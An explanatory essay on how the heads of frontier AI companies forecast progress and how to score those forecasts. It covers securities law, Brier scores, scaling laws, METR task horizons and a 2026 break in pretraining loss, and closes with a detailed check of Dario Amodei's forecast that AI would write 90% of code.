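# How the heads of AI companies forecast progress, and how their forecasts have turned out

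## What executives say about the future, and how a forecast is checked

The heads of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, regularly forecast in public how fast the technology will improve. They also sign contracts for data centres years before they learn whether they were right. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed both in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei was 90% sure that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for many copies of an AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields. He also had a hunch, which he put at 50/50, that it would take only one to three years. But he declined to buy computing capacity as if the hunch were certain, because being wrong by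 a year could bankrupt the company.

There is no contradiction here. A person can think something likely and still refuse to stake a company on it. But anyone who wants to know what Amodei expects now has a stated probability and a purchasing decision to go on, and has to read them differently. The same problem comes up with each of the executives whose forecasts matter most:

- Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a public sale of shares in the United States, on 26 October 2026.
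- Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which submitted its own confidential paperwork for a share sale in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).
- Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
- Elon Musk founded xAI and runs both the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records.

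"Compute" is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. People in the industry measure it in chips, dollars or gigawatts (GW), a unit of electrical power. Amodei put the cost of one gigawatt at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Gigawatt figures can be hard to compare, because one speaker may mean the whole site and another only the computers. Lead time is the gap between ordering something and being able to use it. Amodei put it at a year or two for a data centre.

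Revenue figures are usually given as annualised revenue, or a "run rate", which is the revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than the revenue it has booked. If sales grow tenfold over a year at a steady rate, the run rate at the end of December is about two and a half times the year's total.

The hardest term to define is AGI, artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. Other definitions depend on whether an AI can pursue goals of its own, or automate nearly all of the research that produces the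 next AI.

### Four kinds of statement

A forecast is what someone expects to happen, while a goal is what they aim for. Amodei's 90% figure is a forecast. Tesla's plan to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 was a goal, as are OpenAI's dated targets for automating its own research.

A plan is what someone intends to do, and it can change without anyone having been wrong about the world. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its share-sale documents, which it said gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions. It filed publicly in October, but it could have dropped the idea without breaking any promise.

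A commitment is different again, because a contract binds the speaker. Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and that it owes much of that no matter how little its customers use. A commitment is evidence of belief, since few people sign for such sums without expecting to be able to pay, but it doesn't give a date or probability for AGI.

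These distinctions matter most when something fails to happen. Suppose a chief executive thinks a factory has a 30% chance of reaching some output by December, but announces that output as the goal because an ambitious target makes people work harder. If the factory falls short, the executive's expectation was still good, because they thought a shortfall was more likely. If they had said "I am 90% sure we will get there", the same shortfall would count against their judgement. So a missed goal shows that the effort fell short or the target was ambitious, and only a missed forecast is evidence of how well the speaker predicts the future.

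In practice, goals and forecasts are mixed together. Tesla announced in October 2017 that "production bottlenecks" had made it miss its third-quarter targets, and a month later it pushed back the date for producing 5,000 cars a week, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Shareholders sued, alleging that Tesla knew it could not hit the target but kept saying it was "on track", according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2021). Someone who says a goal is on track is also making a forecast, because they are telling listeners to expect the goal to be met.

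In Amodei's interview, by contrast, an apparent plan was largely a forecast of demand. Patel told him that Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028. Amodei treated this as a very uncertain estimate and added that profit could come as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

### Forward-looking statements in US law

US securities law doesn't make these distinctions. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a single protected category, the "forward-looking statement". Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, the category includes projections of revenue, income or capital spending, "plans and objectives of management for future operations", and the assumptions behind any of these. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that Tesla's goal of making 5,000 cars a week was "unquestionably" a forward-looking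 statement.

The protection, known as a safe harbour, applies to private lawsuits. A company is not liable if it identified the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make results differ. It is also not liable if the investor cannot prove that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading, so a sincere forecast is protected even if it turns out to be badly wrong. The section creates no duty to update a forecast that has become outdated. In the Tesla case, the lower court wrote in 2018 that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets".

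Two rules exclude an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, from this protection. The safe harbour covers only companies that were already filing regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when they made the statement, and a company going public usually was not. Congress also excluded any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering". Anthropic was still a private company when Amodei spoke to Patel, so the statutory safe harbour did not cover that interview either.

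Such companies can still rely on the courts' "bespeaks caution" doctrine. It protects both private and public companies if they give enough warning and do not mean to deceive, according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a compliance guide from the law firm Venable. The firm therefore recommends including the warnings in any offering document. This is presumably why SpaceX's prospectus warns investors not to rely too heavily on its statements about future market size, even though the statute would not protect those statements.

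The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that the IPO exclusion in practice prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections, which harms investors. The SEC can change this by rule. Its chair, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that staff were working on the rules for IPO communications, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Quarterly SEC Round-Up*. For now, a prospectus is a poor source for an executive's real expectations, and the numbers tend to appear in podcasts and essays instead. Anthropic's prospectus included the sentence "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time", which forecasts a direction without giving a size or date.

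### Scoring a forecast

The legal test concerns whether a forecast was honest and whether it came with a warning. Checking its accuracy requires a date, a defined quantity, and resolution criteria, which are conditions set in advance for judging whether the forecast came true.

Amodei told Patel it was hard for him to see that there would not be "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030". This is easier to check than most such statements because it has a date and something countable. But it leaves open whether "trillions" starts at one or two, whether chipmakers count, and whether the revenue is a calendar year's total or a run rate, which in a fast-growing industry could reach the threshold many months sooner. One workable version would be "AI developers' combined revenue for calendar 2029, from their published accounts, is at least $2 trillion." A different threshold would also work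 if it were set before 2029.

Amodei attached no probability to that forecast, and without one a checker can only mark it right or wrong. With a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A forecast's score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

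| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

Squaring penalises confident errors heavily. Someone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe.

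Under this formula, the 50/50 hunch about the next three years that Amodei gave in the interview will score 0.25 whatever happens, so the score won't show whether the hunch was good. His ten-year forecast could score much better or worse, but he gave more than one number, and a scorer would have to decide which he meant. He said 90% early on, and later "99%, 95%" that "all this" would happen in ten years, after the conversation had turned to AI that could replace a human video editor. If the ten years pass without a country of geniuses, the penalty will be 0.81 for the 90% forecast and 0.98 for the 99% one.

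The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since even a well-judged 90% forecast fails one time in ten. A better test is whether the person is calibrated, meaning that the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made five forecasts at 90% would get all five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An overconfident one, whose "90%" events happen only 70% of the time, would still do so 17% of the time. A perfect record over five forecasts is therefore only modest evidence that an executive is calibrated rather than overconfident. After a hundred forecasts, the two kinds of forecaster would be easy to tell apart, because the calibrated one would get around 90 right and the overconfident one around 70.

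No AI executive has a hundred resolved forecasts with probabilities attached, and the forecasts they do have are correlated. Amodei's expectations about coding, scientific research and revenue all depend on models continuing to improve steadily. If they do, his forecasts will tend to come true together, so a run of successes is weaker evidence of his skill than the same number of independent successes would be. Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting as a whole lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge calibration.

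### How statements escape scoring

Many statements are never scored, most often because a term is undefined. In early 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which doesn't specify a definition. Hassabis was more exact and spoke of a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit. Both remarks appear in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*. Wording can make a large difference to a forecast. In one large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap comes from diffusion, the spread of an ability from the laboratory into ordinary use. An AI researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045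 could therefore both be right.

The word "could" has a similar effect. Amodei told Patel "we could have models that are a country of geniuses" in one to two years. That sentence alone is compatible with a probability of 5% or 95%, and no outcome can refute it. It is a forecast only because he gave odds elsewhere in the conversation.

Some forecasts give a window, such as "a few years", whose dates move forward each time the forecast is repeated. Axios observed that "a few years" is a convenient distance, near enough to tantalise but far enough off that most people will have forgotten the promise by then. Adding the window to the date of the forecast gives fixed dates to check. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei was "relatively confident" that models would gradually get better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years, which means by January 2027 or January 2028. His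 February 2026 forecast of one to three years runs from February 2027 to February 2029. The start of the window therefore moved by one month and the end by thirteen, though the comparison is loose because the two forecasts describe the AI differently.

It is harder to catch a forecaster who redefines a forecast after the fact, because he may do so sincerely. Amodei reminded Patel of his own forecast that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and said that this had happened, "at least at some places". The forecast, as he restated it, was not limited to particular places. If he had named them at the outset, a checker would have known whose code to count.

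## What the forecasts are built from

Amodei told Patel in the same interview that AI had improved over the previous three years about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". Models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD-level work. Like most forecasts from AI companies, his extend a steady trend and add a judgement about what AI will be able to do by then. That judgement is hard to check. The four main trends, which are easier to check, are the error that models make in predicting text, the length of the tasks they complete, the results of models that a company has not released, and the company's own revenue.

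### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers call its error the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average error over every token in the test. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a loss of 0.69 means the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 50%.

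A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the compute and data used in training. Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others published the best-known ones in 2020. Loss fell as a power law in compute, in the size of the dataset and in the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, as the charts from that paper on the podcast site CoRecursive show. For compute, the formula is:

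L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. The 2020 paper put the exponent α at about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The returns are poor but predictable, so a developer can fit the curve on small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for this purpose in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

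To get a date from the formula, a forecaster has to assume how fast compute will grow and how much more each unit of it will achieve as methods improve. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) examined the second assumption by training small models on different combinations of each year's public model design and public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone who extends the past trend is therefore also assuming that datasets will keep improving. The curve must also flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but the level at which it will flatten is unknown.

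Loss also doesn't fully determine how useful a model is. After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they attempt problems and the training process makes their successful methods more likely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the same effect in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. With the loss held constant, their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

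Amodei's answer is that RL has a scaling law too. He told Patel that performance on mathematics contests is "log-linear" in the length of training, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern in a wide variety of RL tasks. In symbols:

score ≈ a + b × log(training)

Each doubling of training compute adds the same number of points, so steady progress requires compute to keep doubling. Patel pointed out that there is no publicly known scaling law for RL. Companies have published curves for particular tests, but outsiders cannot verify the broader claim.

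Some independent evidence supports a narrower version of this claim. The research group Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, starting at about the time companies began training reasoning models with much more RL. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training may not have focused on such conditions. If so, RL improves models most on the kinds of tasks companies train them for, and a forecast about AI in general depends on those gains carrying over to other tasks. Amodei thinks they already do. Still, he leaves a 10% chance that his forecast for the next decade is wrong, and he attributes about half of that to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel, and the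 other half to disruptions such as a war over Taiwan.

### Task horizons

The evaluation group METR measures something closer to usefulness. Its task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, with extra money for speed or success. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The standard analysis fits a curve of this kind for each model:

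P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the task length at which that probability is one half. The horizon does not mean that the AI works unattended for that long, or that it is reliable on such tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, quotes 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

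METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that by early 2026 METR had a faster estimate for recent models, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI estimated a smaller acceleration in the same measure, 40% from October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

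These differences matter a great deal to anyone who extends the line. The number of months until AI reaches a target is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a working month of 167 hours is 5.1 doublings away and a working year of 2,000 hours is 8.7.

| Horizon reached | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
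| One working month | August 2027 | November 2028 | 15 months |
| One working year | October 2028 | December 2030 | 26 months |

Two people who agree on the data, the method and the target can therefore still make forecasts more than two years apart, solely because they include different models in the trend. Including only recent models gives earlier dates but leaves fewer points to fit.

Errors in the current horizon affect forecasts less than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the faster rate. The doubling time changed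 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short.

It is less clear that every doubling reflects the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth was therefore easy to achieve, and a forecaster can't assume that future doublings will be.

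By December 2026 the two doubling times in the table already imply horizons of about 41 hours and about 17. It is hard to see which is right, because most of METR's human participants had only eight hours, and METR had to estimate the length of tasks at which nobody succeeded. METR's own staff reported the problem in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

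Test results can also overstate the value of the work. For a study in its research *Notes*, METR examined code that recent AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests.

### Unreleased models and revenue

Executives also see models months before anyone else. This is probably their biggest advantage over outside forecasters, and it is the hardest input to check. METR's work on Anthropic shows how little information becomes public even when a company cooperates. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that METR estimated the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical trend, though other explanations remained open. METR's graph included unreleased models, but *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes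 that METR could share almost none of the data behind it. Working from the graph alone, dprkay found that a one-off jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well.

The reason for the acceleration matters even more than its size. If AI is speeding up the research that produces the next AI (recursive self-improvement), growth might keep accelerating. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began that year and continues. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. So each company may have had one speed-up from large-scale RL, at different times. If so, the new trend line is steeper but still straight, and forecasters shouldn't expect it to bend upwards again. Anthropic's internal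 records might show which explanation is right, but outsiders don't have them.

Companies do release some internal figures, including OpenAI's measurements of its own research agents. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in one of its *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The difference between the two figures is a reason for caution, because progress does not rise in proportion to the amount of code.

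Revenue is different because accountants can check it. Amodei cites Anthropic's growth of about tenfold a year as evidence that AI is spreading through the economy very fast, though not instantly. That growth is good evidence that customers find the current models worth paying for, but it doesn't establish when a later model will make scientific discoveries. A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival. Amodei told Patel that the growth couldn't continue forever because "the GDP is only so large".

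### The break in pretraining loss in 2026

All of these methods assume that the trend will hold, but one of the main trends did not hold in 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a measure that companies could use to agree on common safety standards. The losses were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

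Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published METR's analysis. They plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break point. The break fell in February 2026. Before it, loss fell by 0.022 a year, and after it by 0.156 a year:

0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

That is the source of the finding that loss has been falling "about seven times faster". The fit leaves out an even stronger internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give figures from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

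At the old rate, OpenAI would take 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper edge of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. At the new rate, it would take less than five months. Anyone who had extended the older line would have been badly wrong within a year, however precisely they had fitted it.

The scaling law alone can't explain the break. With a fixed exponent, loss falls by a smaller amount each year if compute grows by the same factor each year. The fall speeds up only if a company increases its compute faster than before or learns to use it much better.

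The older line's slope of 0.022 a year is an average of one early drop and a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which equals more than three and a half years of progress at that rate and accounts for nearly all of the improvement before 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

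The new slope might be just as temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong, objects that METR's analysis left out the most obvious explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used existing computing capacity for a few larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". It is a good one because it explains both the plateau and the drop. It also suggests a different forecast. From GPT-4 in early 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. At that rate, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take around a year and a half, much longer than the new line implies and much shorter than the old one implies.

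Some of the break may come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, longer tokens, which are harder to guess, could have hidden some real progress in the flat years. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, partly supports a real change. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because there was no comparable plateau before it. The two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

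The acceleration does not appear in broad measures of capability. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break at that time. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra output, meaning the text they generate while working on a problem. Training can improve that skill without changing the loss. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why capability kept rising while loss was flat and didn't jump when loss fell sharply. A forecaster who judged AI's capability by OpenAI's loss would have been too pessimistic from 2023 to 2025, and could easily be too optimistic now.

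Pachocki wrote that "we could conceivably see" a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He gave no probability. The steep part of the curve covered only about nine months.

### The charge that the forecasts are marketing

Many researchers doubt that executives' forecasts are honest extrapolations. In March 2025, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quoted Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought that even their warnings served this end, because a company that calls its technology "so dangerous that only I can operate it" makes everyone else dependent on it.

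The sceptics also had a technical argument. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that scaling up language models would not by itself produce human-level AI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to lead to AGI. OpenAI's training losses have since shown that its pretraining had stalled at the time, but its models kept improving through RL, and pretraining gains resumed in 2026. The improvements from RL count against the respondents' view only if RL was a "current approach" in early 2025, and the survey's wording is unclear on that.

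One reply to Kersting is that executives know things that outsiders don't. This can be tested, though slowly, when a company later publishes what it knew. According to the satirical news site tokenfeed, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" at the launch of GPT-5.5 and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". The losses published in November support both remarks. They had been flat for years, with GPT-5.5 scoring about the same as GPT-4.5, before GPT-6.2 did far better. This is only one case, and "extremely significant" is too vague to score, but someone interested only in marketing probably wouldn't have volunteered that progress was slow.

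Another reply is that the companies have staked enormous sums on being right. Outsiders can check the sums in contracts and accounts, but the spending is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Kersting argued that investment creates a reason to talk up the technology, and an executive who has signed the contracts has that reason whether or not the forecast was sincere. Much of the money also belongs to other people. Comparing what a company buys with what its public forecast would justify would be a better test, since a company that privately expected less than it said should buy less.

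Defenders add that warnings about dangerous AI hurt the speaker's own business. Some may, by inviting regulation or frightening customers, but Kersting's theory also predicts warnings, so their existence can't decide between the two views. An action that puts the company at a disadvantage is better evidence. Pachocki wrote that publishing the losses gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and that safety was urgent enough to justify it. That did put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but the figures also showed it improving at a remarkable rate, and it had not published them during the years when they were flat. If it keeps publishing through the next plateau, the case for its sincerity will be much stronger. Even then, outsiders would need some way to audit the numbers. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point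 out that a highly capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss. A company that wanted to look less advanced could use subtler tricks of the same kind.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, gave Barfield an explanation that doesn't assume dishonesty: people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to go and work at the companies pursuing them. This is plausible but does little to defend the forecasts, because if the most optimistic people end up running the companies, their dates will tend to be too early even when they are sincere. Marketing would also make the dates too early, so a record of such forecasts could show that they are biased without showing which of the two is the cause.

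## Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

The dates in Amodei's forecast about code have already passed, which is true of few forecasts by the heads of AI companies. He made the forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in answer to a question about jobs. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

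Amodei spoke on 10 March 2025, according to the blog post *Anthropic CEO predicted '90% of Code will be made by AI'* (2025). The window for 90% therefore ran from 10 June to 10 September 2025, and the date for essentially all code was 10 March 2026. Only the 90% forecast can be scored, because he qualified the other with "we may be", which is compatible with any outcome.

Amodei attached no probability to his forecast, but *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests one. If the middle of his window, four and a half months, was his median, he was in effect about 65% confident that AI would write 90% of code within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.12 if the forecast came true and 0.42 if it did not.

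He also didn't say whose code he meant. He later applied the forecast to Anthropic and some of its customers, but the question at CFR was about employment in general, and he went on to talk about "every industry". Most listeners would have thought he meant everybody's code. Fore (2025) reported it that way three days later in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*.

He also didn't say how to count the code. A software company keeps its products in a shared codebase, and engineers "merge" a change when they add it, usually after a review. They also write a lot of code that they never merge, such as a script that someone runs once and deletes. AI wrote a much larger share of the throwaway code than of the merged code in 2025, so whether the forecast came true at Anthropic depends on which code is counted.

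### Anthropic's own code

According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In September 2025, when the forecast's window closed, Amodei put the share at "70, 80, 90%". The following month he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was the case "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

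Redwood Research examined the claim in a post at about the same time. It concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and that the company average was closer to 50%. If all useful code counted, including one-off scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The post relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check the 50% figure.

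Anthropic's later disclosures support Redwood's conclusion, though. The company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. If the share had already been 90% in September 2025, it would have had to fall while the models were getting much better. In November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that Claude had made more than 90% of code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged lines, Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026, eight to twelve months later than forecast.

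The forecast may have been slightly less late than that, because the figure for May understates Claude's share. The 20% of code that Anthropic did not credit to Claude includes lines that older, non-AI tools generated. If half of that 20% came from such tools, for example, Claude would have written 80 of every 90 lines written by either Claude or a person, or 89%.

Redwood estimated that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months from the date of the forecast, which meant between December 2025 and June 2026. That estimate was much closer than Amodei's, but may still have been too early. The post's author also estimated having beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit" under a different, logarithmic scoring rule. A forecaster who wins by one bit gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did. If Amodei's forecast implied a 35% chance of missing the deadline, the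 author's implied a little over 70%.

### Other companies and the rest of the world

The forecast failed by a wide margin at other large software companies. In April 2025, Satya Nadella estimated that AI wrote perhaps 20% to 30% of Microsoft's code, and Sundar Pichai said it wrote more than 30% of Google's. Pichai used a generous measure, counting code in which engineers had accepted an AI's suggestion. Google would still have had to nearly triple its share in under five months to meet the deadline.

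Some individuals had AI write 100% of their code. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that he had submitted 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon had also stopped writing code himself. Both men work for companies that sell coding tools, and people who have given up manual coding are the most likely to report how much of their code AI writes. Their accounts show that a skilled engineer could work this way by early 2026, but not what share of the code AI wrote on average at any company.

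Journalists judged that the forecast had failed for code worldwide. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* noted, once six months had passed, that it hadn't come true, although many developers were adopting AI tools. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. That grade doesn't measure how much code AI was writing, but nobody at the time offered evidence for a figure anywhere near 90%.

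The position in 2026 is much less clear. GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers store their code, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in the whole of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic's report, or about 14 billion a year. Suppose that people went on making a billion commits a year and that AI agents made all the rest:

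AI's share = 1 − 1/14.3 ≈ 93%

This is only a rough illustration. Agents may commit their work in smaller steps than people do, other automated tools also make commits, and many companies keep their code elsewhere. But AI had already made some of the billion commits in 2025, which would raise its share. It is quite possible that the broadest version of Amodei's forecast came true within a year of its deadline, at least by volume, and that much of that code has almost no users.

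| Whose code | Around the deadline | Latest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | About 50% (Redwood Research, October 2025) | Over 90% (September 2026) | Missed, then met 8 to 12 months late |
| Anthropic, with scripts and experiments | Nearer 90% than 50% (Redwood Research) | 90% or more (leaders' estimates) | Roughly met, but hard to measure |
| Leading AI and software companies | Around 30% at Google and 20–30% at Microsoft (April 2025) | Some engineers at 100% | Missed |
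| All code | No good measurement, but clearly below 90% | Commits on GitHub up about 14-fold | Missed, may since have come true |

### Amodei's own verdict

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many users of its models. He said he had made it "about eight or nine months ago", but it had been eleven months, and the forecast's window had closed five months before he spoke. His claim about Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the company's own figure for May if only merged code counts. It is defensible if scripts and experimental code are included, as they were, according to Anthropic's report, in its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more.

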